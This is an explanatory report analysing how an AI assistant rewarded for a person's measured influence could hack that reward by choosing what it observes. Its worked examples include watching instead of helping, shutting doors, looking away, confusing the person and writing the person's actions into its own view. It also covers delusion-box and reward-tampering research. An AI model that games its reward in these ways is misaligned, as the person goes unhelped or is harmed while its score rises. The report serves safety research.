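# Reward hacking by choosing what to observe: the case of assistants rewarded for human influence

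## The robot that closes its eyes, and the assistant rewarded for human influence

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system scores highly on its stated objective in a way that defeats what the designer intended. One objective that may be vulnerable to it, from research on AI assistants, is to increase a person's influence over the future without being told what the person wants. If the assistant measures that influence through its own sensors and also decides where they point, it may be able to raise its score by choosing what it observes, without making the person any better off.

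*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an older and simpler version of the problem, in which an office cleaning robot earns reward for not seeing any messes. The robot can earn this reward by cleaning or by closing its eyes. Suppose it starts with four messes in view, loses a point per step for every mess in view, and can clear one per step. If it cleans, it loses 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 points before the view is clear. If it closes its eyes, it loses no points, but the office stays dirty. In other variants, the robot covers the messes with something it can't see through, or hides from people so that they can't tell it about new kinds of mess.

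Amodei and colleagues give several general causes of reward hacking, and they attribute this one to "partially observed goals". In most reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and error towards higher reward), designers assume that the agent experiences the reward directly, even if it can't see everything else. That assumption works for a video game with a score. But the cleaning robot's task concerns the actual state of the office, which it can only check through imperfect perception. Designers therefore fall back on a reward that they can compute from perception, such as the number of messes the robot sees.

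The *state* is everything that matters about the world at a given moment, which here means where all the messes are. The *observation* is the part of the state that the agent's sensors deliver. An agent works under *partial observability* when its observation leaves out some of the state. The designer cares about the state, but the reward depends on the observation. The robot's actions affect both, though closing its eyes changes only the observation.

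The hack works even if the robot has no false belief, though Amodei and colleagues write that it "may think the office is clean". The reward counts only the messes in view, not those the robot remembers. A robot that remembers all four messes perfectly therefore collects the same reward with its eyes shut as one that believes the office is clean.

A correct reward might score the robot on the number of messes it should expect to be there, given everything it has seen and done so far. If the robot saw four messes and then shut its eyes, the expected number would still be about four, so it would gain nothing. Amodei and colleagues note that there is always a reward of this general kind, a function of actions and observations, that is equivalent to the true objective. They add that it often involves complicated long-term dependencies and is prohibitively hard to use in practice.

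The eye-closing robot also differs from an agent that breaks into its own reward system. Amodei and colleagues treat that case, often called "wireheading", separately and give the example of a game-playing agent that tampers with the sensor that counts the score. The cleaning robot's reward calculation still runs as the designers wrote it, on genuine sensor data. The robot only controls where it looks, which many useful robots need to do.

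### Influence, measured in bits

To see how an assistant could end up in the robot's position, one first needs a way to turn "influence" into a number.

Picture a box with two buttons and a lamp. A person presses the left button half the time and the right button the other half. The left button turns the lamp on, and the right button turns it off. Someone who can't see the buttons, and has to guess whether the lamp is on, faces a fifty-fifty question. Information theory counts the uncertainty in a fifty-fifty question as one bit. Once the guesser learns which button the person pressed, no uncertainty remains. *Mutual information* is the size of that drop, meaning how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

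I(button; lamp) = H(lamp) − H(lamp | button)

H(lamp) is the uncertainty about the lamp beforehand, and H(lamp | button) is the uncertainty that remains once you know which button was pressed. Here the mutual information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the wire is cut, so that the buttons no longer affect the lamp, it falls to 0. If the wire is loose, and the lamp responds correctly nine times in ten and does the opposite the tenth time, knowing the button still leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the mutual information is about 0.53 bits.

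The assistance literature uses a second form of the same quantity. For each outcome, the probability of what the lamp did given the button is divided by its probability when the button is unknown. The quantity is the average of the logarithm of this ratio. With the good wire, the lamp is certain to be on after a left press and has a one-half chance of being on when the button is unknown. The ratio is 2, and its base-2 logarithm is 1 bit, as before.

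The mutual information between two variables can't exceed the uncertainty in either one. If a person always presses the left button, the mutual information between their choice of button and the lamp's state is therefore zero, even if the wiring is perfect, because there is no uncertainty about which button they press.

The measure also does not depend on how much the outcome matters. Amodei and colleagues describe an agent with a button that can cut electricity to a million houses. The agent can either press it or not, so the button contributes at most one bit, the same as the lamp.

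### Empowerment, and the version that follows a person's habits

*Empowerment*, a measure that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in 2005, is the largest mutual information possible between an agent's actions and its future, across all the ways the agent could distribute its choices among its available actions. An agent in a small locked room has low empowerment because it ends up in the same room whatever it does. If it gets a key, its empowerment rises, because within a few steps it could be in many different places, depending on what it did.

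Researchers have often used empowerment as a reward for an agent's own behaviour. Amodei and colleagues discuss the reverse, penalising an agent for having too much of it, and the power button is one of their reasons for thinking that the simple version wouldn't quite work. Another is that if someone is "scribbling down the agent's actions" in a notebook, this counts as maximum empowerment even if the agent's impact on the world is low. The notebook is part of the future state, so anyone who knew that state could recover the actions exactly. A readable record of the actions is enough to make the mutual information between them and the future state high.

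An assistant that pursues *human* empowerment applies the measure to somebody else's actions. The version that matters most here comes from Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. They model a human and a robot who act in the same environment. At each step both choose an action, and the next state depends on the current state and on both actions. The robot's objective is built from this quantity:

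I(human action; future state | present state)

This quantity measures how much knowing what the person does now reduces uncertainty about where things will end up, given the present state. Myers and colleagues mostly call it "empowerment", but their appendix uses "effective empowerment". The second name is better because it distinguishes the quantity from the older one. *Effective empowerment* uses the actions the person actually tends to take, while plain empowerment uses whatever mix of actions would make the number largest.

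Suppose the box has ten buttons, each of which lights its own lamp, and the person only ever uses two of them, equally often. Plain empowerment is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, while effective empowerment is 1 bit. Repairing one of the eight unused buttons may raise plain empowerment, but it can't raise effective empowerment unless the person starts using that button. Myers and colleagues present this as an advantage because their objective favours futures that the person's behaviour points towards over those that are merely possible.

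The "future state" in the formula isn't the very next one. It lies a random number of steps ahead, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how far. At γ = 0.9 the average distance is about ten steps. The full objective then adds up the mutual information over time, with less weight on later steps:

expected value of Σₜ γᵗ · I(human action at t; future state | state at t)

At γ = 0.9, a step ten moves from now gets a weight of about 0.35. Because the objective sums human influence over time, the robot has reason to accept little of it now if that leads to states where the person will have more.

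We can picture the quantity inside the sum geometrically. Each action the person could take leads to a probability distribution over future states. The further apart these distributions are, the more the person's choice matters, and if they coincide it doesn't matter at all. Myers and colleagues equate the mutual information with the distance from the average distribution to the *furthest* one. Strictly, that holds when the person's mix of actions maximises the mutual information, as in plain empowerment. For a person with ordinary habits, mutual information is the average distance from the average distribution, weighted by how often the person takes each action.

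In their appendix, Myers and colleagues condition on the full history of states and of the person's past actions, and they remark that the difference from their main definition stops mattering in practice if the state itself stores the history. But a future state that stores the person's actions is a notebook here too. It reveals the present action exactly, so the mutual information is at its maximum (the uncertainty about what the person will do) however little the action accomplishes. The choice of what to include in the state can therefore distort the measure even if the assistant sees the whole state.

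### Why reward an assistant for this?

The usual way to build a helpful agent is to work out what the person wants and then help them get it. Formally, researchers assume that the person is pursuing some reward function, infer it from the person's behaviour, and have the assistant maximise the inferred function. Myers and colleagues note that this is difficult because people act suboptimally relative to their own goals, may not know their goals, and change their preferences. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025) warns that inferred reward functions are often wrong in practice, and that optimising even a slightly inaccurate one can lead to unsafe behaviour.

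Effective empowerment avoids the inference step. It is well defined for any pattern of behaviour, whether or not the person is maximising anything. To estimate it, the assistant needs to know what the person did and what happened afterwards, but not why the person did it.

Consider a person in a corridor with a block on either side. The person pushes left or right, each half the time, and in both cases stays put. Their action tells an onlooker nothing about where they will be, so over one step the mutual information is zero. An assistant that clears the left-hand block raises it to one bit: after a push to the left the person has moved, and after a push to the right they haven't. The assistant has been helpful without any guess about where the person was trying to go. (If it clears the right-hand block too, the one-step figure doesn't change. "Moved left or stayed" and "moved left or moved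 right" are equally easy to tell apart. Over more steps the second block may matter, since it can open up further places to go.)

Myers and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that influence is a reasonable stand-in for getting what one wants. They assume a person who chooses better actions more often than worse ones, with a coefficient β for how strongly the person favours the better ones. They assume that the person's possible goals spread evenly over the states of the world, and that every state is reachable. For a long enough horizon, their theorem is then

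√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β / e) × (average reward the person achieves)

where e is the constant 2.718… If this holds, an assistant can't push effective empowerment up indefinitely while the person's average reward stays near zero. Myers and colleagues believe it's the first formal link between maximising empowerment and maximising reward.

However, the proof seems to have a gap. One lemma shows that a certain amount of information is at most (β/e)². The next lemma multiplies that limit by the square of a number between 0 and 1, but the first lemma doesn't justify this stricter limit. It's probably best to treat the theorem as a motivating argument until someone repairs that step. Even a repaired version would directly cover only influence over states, not influence that an assistant calculates from a partial view of them.

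Myers and colleagues acknowledge that this approach has a drawback, because people sometimes want things that leave them with fewer options. In their example, a family that decides to have a child will have far fewer choices about where to go on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that tries to stop them for that reason. Even an assistant that measured influence perfectly would have this problem. An assistant that controls what it observes has a second problem, because the number it maximises may no longer track the person's influence at all.

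### The warning

Myers and colleagues set up their method, Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), so that this second problem can't arise. The state in their model covers the human and the robot jointly, and they write that "we do not have separate observations for the human and robot". Both agents choose their actions based on the same complete state, so the robot has no separate view that it could control.

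They return to this in the third of the four limitations they discuss, which is that ESR assumes the human and the robot share a single state space. Where that isn't so, they still expect the objective to produce desirable behaviour much of the time. But they say care is necessary in "cases where the agent can restrict the information in its own observations", because this "could lead to reward hacking". The other limitations are that the assistant needs access to the person's actions, which may be hard to observe in practice; that it has to learn by trial and error while it interacts; and that they tested only with simulated humans.

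Myers and colleagues give the warning in one sentence, without an example or a citation. They don't describe what the assistant would do or which feature of the objective would reward it for doing so. The published conference version of *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* lists *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* among its references, so they presumably knew about the cleaning robot, but they don't draw the connection in that sentence. They also don't report having seen the behaviour, so it's reasonable to read the warning as a caution from people who know the method well.

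The warning concerns an assistant that has some control over what it observes, so it is narrower than a general worry about partial observability. An assistant with one fixed camera that misses half the room may estimate the person's influence poorly, but it can't improve its score by pointing the camera somewhere else. Myers and colleagues say they plan to test ESR in environments with "partial observability over the human's state". Such a test would be relevant to the warning only if the assistant could also affect what it observes.

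The first limitation on their list may be connected to the third, although they don't link the two. Effective empowerment relates the person's action to the future state, and outside a simulation the assistant would probably have to perceive both. A robot that turns its camera could change how well it sees both what the person is doing and what results.

The assistant also differs from the cleaning robot in how it is scored. The robot loses points for what it sees, so seeing less obviously helps it. The assistant's score is an amount of information, so you would normally expect it to fall when the assistant throws away information about how things turned out. If restricting its observations can raise the score, the reason must be in how the formula uses those observations.

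## What changes when influence is measured through the agent's own view

Effective empowerment relates the person's present action to the future state, given the present state. An assistant that can't see everything has neither state, so the natural substitute is to put its observations in both places:

I(human action; future observation | present observation)

In this report, *observed influence* (not a standard name) is effective empowerment computed from the assistant's view, and *true influence* is effective empowerment computed from the full state. The assistant's *view* is what its sensors cover at a given moment, which depends on where it points them.

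This assistant gets no reward if it permanently blocks its view. A blank observation looks the same whatever the person does, so its mutual information with the person's actions is zero, the lowest possible value. The cleaning robot, by contrast, got the best possible score from a blank view. Static on the sensor wouldn't help the assistant either. Csaky (2026), in *Prediction and Empowerment*, a working draft on agents with limited sight, points out that an agent can easily inflate a reward for varied observations by acting at random. But static is as unpredictable to someone who knows what the person did as to someone who doesn't, so it adds nothing to the mutual information. To raise its score by choosing its view, the assistant has to see some things and miss others.

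ESR's method of estimating influence roughly shows how that could work. ESR trains one model to predict the future from the present state and both agents' actions, and a second model to predict it without the person's action. The assistant's reward is the difference between the log probabilities that the two models assign to the future that occurred. If both models get observations instead of states, the difference can shrink because the observations capture less of the person's effect. It can also grow if the second model loses information it needed.

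The worked examples below show both effects. They are hypothetical and use round numbers to keep the arithmetic short.

### Whose sensors?

Measuring influence through the agent's sensors was part of the original idea of empowerment. Salge, Glackin and Polani's survey, *Empowerment* (2013), defines it as the influence an agent's actuators have on what its own sensors later register, and calls it a combined measure of controllability and observability. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) states that influence therefore adds to an agent's empowerment only to the extent that the agent can observe it. According to *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), early work equated the sensors with the whole world, and so measured influence on everything instead of only on what the agent can perceive.

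An agent measuring its own influence can defensibly leave out effects it never perceives, since it can make little deliberate use of them. *Changing the Environment* argues that an organism with evolved sensors, if it maximises empowerment, will move towards states where its actions are most effective, and that these states best match the niche it evolved for. An assistant, however, uses its own sensors to measure the influence of a person's actions, so it may miss an effect that is obvious to the person who caused it.

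The choice of sensor determines what counts as influence. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) represents the sensor as a matrix that selects the parts of the state an agent seeks to control. In an example from *Changing the Environment*, the computation includes only location sensors, so empowerment measures only how much the agent can affect its future location. A designer would normally make this selection in advance, but an assistant that turns its own camera changes the selection as it acts, and its reward depends on the result.

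### Watching instead of helping

In this example, a person works at a cabinet with eight drawers, four of which are blocked by a crate. At each step, the person tries one of the eight at random. If the drawer isn't blocked, it opens, then springs shut before the next step. For now, the state records only which drawer is open.

While the crate is there, half of the person's tries open nothing, and each free drawer opens one time in eight. The uncertainty about the outcome is ½ × 1 + 4 × ⅛ × 3 = 2 bits. The person's choice determines the outcome, so their influence is also 2 bits. Without the crate, there are eight equally likely outcomes, and the influence is 3 bits.

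The assistant can stand and watch the cabinet, or it can go off to fetch a trolley and move the crate, which takes four steps with the drawers out of view. Over ten steps the totals in bits are:

| | Observed influence | True influence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Watch | 10 × 2 = 20 | 10 × 2 = 20 |
| Move the crate | 4 × 0 + 6 × 3 = 18 | 4 × 2 + 6 × 3 = 26 |

The assistant scores higher by leaving the crate where it is. Moving it gains one bit per step for six steps, but the assistant misses two bits per step during the four steps it spends away. The person doesn't share that loss, because the free drawers open just as well when nobody is watching.

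With more time, helping gives the higher observed total. Over T steps, the total is 2T for watching and 3(T − 4) for helping, so the two tie at T = 12 and helping is ahead after that. Over 20 steps, helping gives 48 and watching gives 40, so an assistant that plans far enough ahead moves the crate.

With discounting, the corresponding condition is that γ⁴ exceeds 2/3, so γ must be above about 0.904. Myers and colleagues use 0.9 as their standard setting, and at that value watching wins narrowly, by 20 to 19.7. The comparison depends on invented numbers, so it doesn't predict anything about ESR, but it shows that a fairly patient assistant can still choose the hack. Myers and colleagues also tried a greedy version, with γ set to 0, which takes the most empowering action at each step. It did much worse than the standard version even with the full state in view. Under observed influence, a greedy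 assistant would never go for the trolley, however much good that would do.

A long horizon favors helping here only because the help lasts. If somebody puts the crate back every ten steps, each round repeats the comparison of 20 with 18, and watching earns more reward however far ahead the assistant plans.

### Keeping the person in view

Suppose the assistant has a camera fixed on one room. At each step the person puts a cup down in one of four places in that room, each equally likely, so their influence is 2 bits and the camera captures all of it. The assistant could open a door to a second room with twelve more places. If the person then uses all sixteen equally often, their influence rises to log₂ 16 = 4 bits.

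An assistant that wants to empower people ought to open doors. Du and colleagues, who introduced the earlier method Assistance via Empowerment in *AvE* (2020), illustrate it with a robot that works out that the person's empowerment would rise if two more doors were open. With the fixed camera, though, the assistant sees the cup in only four of the sixteen cases. In the other twelve it sees an empty room, and it can't tell them apart. Its observed influence is

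4 × (1/16) × 4 + (12/16) × log₂(16/12) = 1 + 0.31 = 1.31 bits

Opening the door therefore doubles the person's influence but lowers the assistant's score by about a third. If the door were already open, the assistant would have a reason to shut it.

This assistant can't control its camera, but it can still hack its reward by keeping the person in view. Read narrowly, the warning from Myers and colleagues about agents that restrict their own observations would not cover this case. A designer who bolted the camera to the wall to prevent reward hacking would stop the assistant from pointing it at the person, but not from keeping the person in front of it.

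A movable camera would help here. If the assistant opens the door and turns the camera to the second room, it can distinguish twelve of the sixteen outcomes but cannot tell the other four apart. Its observed influence is then 12 × (1/16) × 4 + ¼ × 2 = 3.5 bits. It gets only 2 bits with the door shut, so it opens the door.

Some of Csaky's results quantify how much can go wrong in cases like this. When the state determines the observation, then for any fixed mix of actions, observed influence falls short by the uncertainty about the state that remains after the observation. With the door open and the camera fixed, the assistant sees an empty room three-quarters of the time, and the cup could then be in any of twelve places. The remaining uncertainty is ¾ × log₂ 12 = 2.69 bits, which is the difference between 4 and 1.31.

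A shortfall can mislead the assistant only if it differs between options. If the camera missed 2.69 bits whatever the assistant did, the assistant would still rank its options correctly. Csaky proves that when you optimise one score in place of another, your loss on the second is at most the *spread* of the difference between them across the available options. He states this for scores between 0 and 1, but the argument also works in bits. For the door, the difference between true and observed influence is 0 if it stays shut and 2.69 if it opens, so the spread is 2.69, and the loss is 2. For the crate, the differences are 0 and 8, so the spread is 8, and the loss is 6. The camera causes a loss in both cases because it misses more influence when the assistant helps.

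### Hiding the future and hiding the present

Observed influence never exceeded true influence in either example. This follows from the *data-processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory. If a second signal is produced entirely from a first, it can't contain more information about the original source than the first does. The person's action affects the future state, and the camera turns that state into an observation, so the observation can't contain more information about the action than the state does.

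Csaky's version is I(actions; observation | x) ≤ I(actions; state | x), where x is the starting situation. It holds if the actions affect the observation only through the state, and if x is fixed and known on both sides of the inequality. An agent that can write directly to its own sensors breaks the first condition. The best-known example is the *delusion box*, a device in a thought experiment that lets an agent rewrite what it observes.

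Observed influence doesn't meet the second condition because it replaces both the present and future states with observations. The inequality doesn't cover replacing the present state. Hiding part of that state can raise the measured influence, whereas hiding part of the future state can only lower it.

### Ignorance counted as influence

Suppose one of two lamps is lit, with equal probability, and a person points at the lit one. Pointing does nothing to the lamps, so the person has no influence over them. When the formula is applied to the full state, it correctly gives a true influence of 0 bits, because once you know which lamp is lit now, you know which will be lit a moment later, and learning where the person pointed adds nothing.

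A robot that looks away until the person has pointed, and then looks at the lamps, instead records one bit of influence by the person. Before it knows where the person pointed, it is equally likely to see either lamp. Once it knows, it can perfectly predict which lamp it will see, so its uncertainty falls by one bit.

The comparison between ESR's two models explains why. Normally, the model that isn't given the person's action can predict the lamp from the robot's earlier observation of it. If the robot looks away first, this model lacks that observation and can't predict the lamp reliably. The other model still predicts well, because the person's pointing reveals what the robot didn't look at. The robot has therefore widened the gap between the models by making one of them worse. Hiding the *future* from the robot wouldn't do this, because it would remove what both models are meant to predict.

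An assistant that never checks the weather sees someone take an umbrella and later sees wet pavement. This measure would wrongly count taking the umbrella as having some influence on the rain.

The chain rule of information theory puts a limit on the inflation. Write A for the person's action, F for what the assistant sees later, M for what the assistant knows now, and S for the full present state. Then

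I(A; F | M) ≤ I(A; S, F | M) = I(A; S | M) + I(A; F | M, S)

The left-hand side is observed influence. The last term on the right is at most the true influence, by the data-processing inequality, provided the assistant's memories add nothing once the full state is known. The remaining term, I(A; S | M), measures how strongly the person's action responds to things the assistant doesn't know. In the lamp example, this term is one bit and makes up the whole score. The hack therefore raises the score most when people react to their surroundings and the assistant doesn't know what they are reacting to.

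Hiding the present state can also lower the measured influence. Suppose that instead of pointing, the person has a button that toggles a lamp on or off, and presses it half the time. A robot that saw the lamp beforehand can tell from its later state whether the person pressed the button, so the influence is 1 bit. If the robot didn't see the lamp beforehand, and it was equally likely to be on or off, the robot can't infer anything about the button from the lamp's later state. It therefore has to look first to get any credit. In general, the robot gains by not observing what the person only responds to, but loses if it doesn't observe what the person changes.

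Memory also limits the hack. Suppose the robot remembers which lamp was lit when it last looked. If the lamps never change, it already knows which one is lit, and looking away brings no reward. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the lit lamp has changed since then, the robot's uncertainty is about 0.47 bits, and that is the most it can record. If it stays away for two such intervals, the chance that its memory is wrong rises to 18%, and the maximum rises to 0.68 bits. So an assistant with a good memory can only get credit for changes that happened while it wasn't looking, though in a busy house that could still be quite a lot.

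*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) addresses a related difficulty in a setting where everyone sees the full state. The aim is to put an upper limit on how much an onlooker could learn about a person's goal from the sequence of states. Although the goal affects those states only through the person's actions, the data-processing inequality can't be used, because the actions also respond to earlier states. The paper instead uses *directed information*, which counts, at each step, only what the person's actions so far reveal about the new state beyond what earlier states already revealed.

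Directed information is correctly zero for the pointing person, but calculating it requires the earlier states, which the robot avoided looking at. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues assume full observability throughout and say that partial observability would change their argument.

### Making the person harder to predict

Mutual information can't exceed the uncertainty about the person's action. The robot with the lamps raised that limit by knowing less about what the person was responding to. An assistant could also raise it by changing how the person behaves.

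For example, a person might have two labelled switches in front of the assistant's camera, one for a light and one for a fan. The person wants the light nine times in ten and always presses the right switch, so their influence is about 0.47 bits. If the assistant peels off the labels, the person has to guess and presses each switch half the time. Their influence rises to 1 bit, but their chance of getting what they want falls from 100% to 50%. The assistant would have to keep swapping the switches to stop the person from learning which is which.

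True influence also rises here, so the problem is with effective empowerment itself and would remain even if the assistant saw everything. A partial view makes it worse, because the assistant is rewarded for confusion within its view and isn't penalized for influence the person loses elsewhere. If the person spends so long fumbling with the switches that they never reach the workshop next door, they lose the 2 bits of influence they would have had there, out of the assistant's view. Their true influence falls, but the assistant's score still rises by 0.53 bits.

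Ruiz-Serra and colleagues formalise the underlying point. They show that a person who pursues a known goal in a fully determined way generates no directed information, however much they achieve. Directed information measures variation in the person's actions that shows up in the world, and this person's actions have no such variation. If the goal is unknown, an onlooker's uncertainty about it supplies some. In their simulations of people who always take the best action for their goal, all the measured influence was information about which goal the person had. They conclude that maximising directed information and pursuing a goal are opposite activities, because the first requires randomness and the second tends to eliminate it.

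An assistant can also act on the same incentive in a benign way. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) treats predictable text as text with low empowerment, and trains an assistant to write it on the person's behalf. The assistant chooses the longest completion whose likelihood under a language model stays above a threshold. The person skips the boilerplate and makes the decisions that were hard to predict, such as design choices in a program. This assistant raises the share of unpredictable actions by taking over the predictable ones. A score that counts only bits per action can't distinguish it from the assistant that peels off labels, which makes predictable actions unpredictable.

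### The note-taker and the camera

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) discusses penalizing an AI system for its empowerment, and notes that someone writing down the system's actions would cause false alarms. If an assistant is instead rewarded for a person's empowerment, writing down that person's actions becomes an easy way to earn reward, and the assistant can do the writing itself.

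The assistant may not even have to write anything down. In the cabinet example, the state recorded only which drawer was open. Suppose the camera also shows the person's hands. The assistant can then tell all eight choices apart, because it sees which drawer the person tugs even if that drawer is stuck. Its observed influence is 3 bits at every step, whether or not the crate is in place. Over ten steps, watching earns 30 and moving the crate earns 18. A longer horizon no longer favors moving the crate, since 3T is greater than 3(T − 4) for every T.

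A full-state measure would also count the hands if the designer included them in the state. A designer with access to the full state can leave them out of the calculation, but an assistant that chooses its own view can put them back in.

Because empowerment also ignores how much an outcome matters, the assistant may watch the wrong thing. A person's doodling might produce many bits a minute, while locking the front door produces at most one bit a night. An assistant that can watch only one of these earns more reward by watching the doodling.

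Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a case where this preference has serious consequences even in full view. A person has four possible goals and three steps. The robot can either block the goals and let the person flip any of seven switches unrelated to them, or freeze the switches and let the person reach a goal. With the switches enabled, the person has eight options at each step (flip one of the seven, or none), which gives 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits. With the goals enabled, the person can reach one of the four goals at one of the three steps, or reach none, which gives 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 outcomes, or about 3.7 bits. Plain empowerment therefore scores the switches higher, even though the person can then reach nothing they might want.

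Effective empowerment avoids this particular mistake as long as the person doesn't fidget with the switches. A person who cares only about the goals leaves the switches alone, so their measured influence with the switches enabled is zero.

Amodei and colleagues also object to penalizing an agent for having influence, because the agent might destroy a vase to remove its own option of breaking it later. An assistant rewarded for a person's influence instead has a reason to preserve that person's options. But under observed influence, it only has a reason to preserve the options it can see, and it may even have a reason to remove the others, as it did when it shut the door to the second room.

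### What happens to the link with reward

According to the theorem of Myers and colleagues, the square root of effective empowerment is at most β/e times the average reward the person achieves. Two of its assumptions matter here in their exact form. First, the person chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × the expected reward from that action), where the expectation accounts for the robot's actual behaviour. Second, the person's possible reward functions average to zero on every state. If we set aside the apparent gap in the proof and suppose that the theorem holds, what happens when an assistant maximises observed influence instead of effective empowerment?

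The inequality still holds in the crate and door examples. Observed influence is at most true influence there, so if true influence sets a minimum for the person's reward, observed influence sets a lower one. The theorem also requires a long horizon. This helps with the crate, because an assistant that looks far enough ahead moves it, but not with the door, because the assistant has a reason to keep it shut at every step, however far ahead it looks.

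However, a valid minimum can still rank the options wrongly. Over ten steps, true influence totals 20 for watching and 26 for helping, so an assistant that maximises it chooses to help, the option with the higher guaranteed minimum. Observed influence totals 20 for watching and 18 for helping. Both of these totals still support correct statements about the least reward the person can expect, but an assistant that maximises observed influence wrongly chooses to watch.

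The lamp example violates the inequality. If the person's actions change nothing, the person can't steer the world towards the states they value. Since the possible reward functions average to zero on every state, the person's reward also averages to zero. With true influence, the theorem's inequality becomes 0 ≤ 0. With observed influence, the score is positive but the reward is still zero, whatever the value of β. An assistant could therefore raise its score while the person gained nothing, which the theorem was meant to rule out.

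The person who points at lamps isn't the kind of person the theorem describes. If no action affects someone's reward, the first assumption implies that they choose among their actions completely at random. Their pointing would then have no connection to the lamps, and a robot that looked away would record nothing. The example needs somebody who responds to the world even when they gain nothing by it. Real people constantly do this when they point at things, read signs aloud, and remark on the weather.

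The person with the umbrella fits the theorem better, since staying dry is worth something to them and their average reward is therefore above zero. The theorem doesn't determine whether the inflated score exceeds what the inequality allows, because its proof concerns influence given the full history of states.

The first assumption also rules out the assistant that peels off labels, because a person who knows what each switch does, given the robot's current behavior, doesn't need labels. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show how much depends on this knowledge. They compare an interface that delivers, 90% of the time, whichever of two goals the person pursues with one that swaps the two goals, so that a person who carries on as before never gets what they were after. An onlooker learns 0.9 bits about the person's goal in both cases. They credit Reddy, Levine and Dragan with an earlier example of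 the same problem, in which randomly shuffling an interface's key bindings does not change the information between a user's commands and the next state.

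## Formal results on agents that control what they perceive

The assistant in the worked examples can only choose where to look. In the best-known formal work on agents that control their own perception, the agents have a stronger power: they can rewrite whatever their sensors deliver. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked which kinds of agent would use it.

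### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau split the agent's surroundings into an inner environment, which is the world itself, and a delusion box that sits between the world and the agent. The inner environment produces an observation, the box applies some function to it, and the agent receives the result. At each step, the agent chooses both an action in the world and the program the box will run. The box initially passes observations through unchanged.

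The agents are idealised planners that no real computer could run. They weigh every computable environment consistent with what they have seen, so if such an agent deceives itself, the fault lies in its objective and not in poor planning. Ring and Orseau compare four objectives.

A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of its observation, so it programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1. It does this even if it isn't certain that the box exists. If it expects an average reward of r without the box, it starts using the box no later than when the probability it assigns to the box existing exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is 2/3 for r = 0.5.

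A goal-seeking agent has a goal defined by what it observes, and the value of reaching that goal halves with each step of delay. It uses the box when faking the observations is quicker than achieving them honestly. If the honest route takes four steps and the fake takes one, the agent chooses the fake whenever the fake has more than a one-in-eight chance of working. A prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation, so it programs the box to show something predictable.

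The exception is the knowledge-seeking agent, which gains by ruling out environments it had considered possible. It learns nothing about the inner environment from a display it programmed itself, so using the box constantly would leave it knowing less than it could have. Ring and Orseau argue that the optimal version of this agent "will not consistently use the delusion box", which allows for occasional use. They present their results as "statements" with "arguments" instead of theorems with proofs. Their argument for this result concerns a version of the agent that already knows the true environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

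They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. This goes well beyond their argument about self-deception, since an agent can be curious about the world without helping the people in it.

An assistant rewarded for observed influence would use the box, even though its score, like the knowledge-seeker's, is made of information. Suppose it sees which of eight drawers a person tries, and programs the box to print the drawer's number in a corner of its next observation. That observation now reveals the person's action, so the measured influence is 3 bits, however many of the drawers are stuck. The knowledge-seeker gains nothing from text that it wrote itself, but the influence formula compares the later observation with what the assistant knew *before* the person acted, so anything the assistant wrote down in between counts as new information.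 The note-taker example works the same way, except that here the notes are inside the sensor.

The program in a delusion box can also blank out half the picture, so an assistant that masks part of its own view has a weak delusion box, which can remove parts of an observation but not add to it. Turning a camera is different because it brings in parts of the world that the original observation didn't contain. In Ring and Orseau's terms, it is an action in the inner environment.

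The second half of the paper lets the environment alter the agent's own code. The reinforcement-learning agent then behaves as if its only task were to survive, because its reward is fixed at the maximum and only the loss of its code can lower its score. It can still watch for danger, since it only has to overwrite the reward. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite their observations, so they can't see danger coming. Either can happen to an assistant, which keeps nearly all of its sight if it prints the person's actions in a corner of its view but loses some if it scores by looking away.

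### Tampering with the function or with its input

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two things that an agent might corrupt. Its running example is a grid in which the agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area.

In one version, two squares of the grid hold the numbers that set the value of diamonds and rocks. An agent that walks over these squares can make diamonds and rocks each worth a point, and then it collects both. This is *reward function tampering*, in which the observations are accurate but the agent has changed the rule that scores them. In the other version, the rule is fixed and counts the diamonds that the agent sees in the goal area. The agent sees four squares at a time and can add fake diamonds to its view, like pictures taped to a camera lens. It earns the most by adding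 four fakes and walking to the goal area. This is *input tampering*, in which the rule is unchanged but is applied to false observations. The delusion box is an extreme case.

Everitt and colleagues analyse both with *causal influence diagrams*. These are graphs with nodes for the agent's decisions, for its rewards and for everything else that matters, and with arrows for what may affect what. An agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause something if it can cause it and doing so would raise its reward. That is only possible if the thing lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. For input tampering the path is

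action → relation between sensor and world → observation → reward

The camera's direction is second on this path, so the diagram leaves open the possibility that an assistant will choose its view to raise its score. The diagram can't show that the assistant will do so, because an arrow means only that one thing *may* affect another. Everitt and colleagues point out that a diagram can therefore rule out an instrumental goal but can't prove that one exists.

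Everitt and colleagues might not call the assistant's behaviour tampering, though. A reward function relies on some relation between the observations and the task-relevant parts of the state, and they accept that this relation will vary, for instance when the agent turns its head. Tampering starts when the agent pushes the relation outside its intended range. Anyone who gives a household assistant a movable camera presumably intends it to move the camera, so standing and watching a cabinet would be ordinary gaming of a badly chosen reward. They say their design principles leave open how to choose a good reward.

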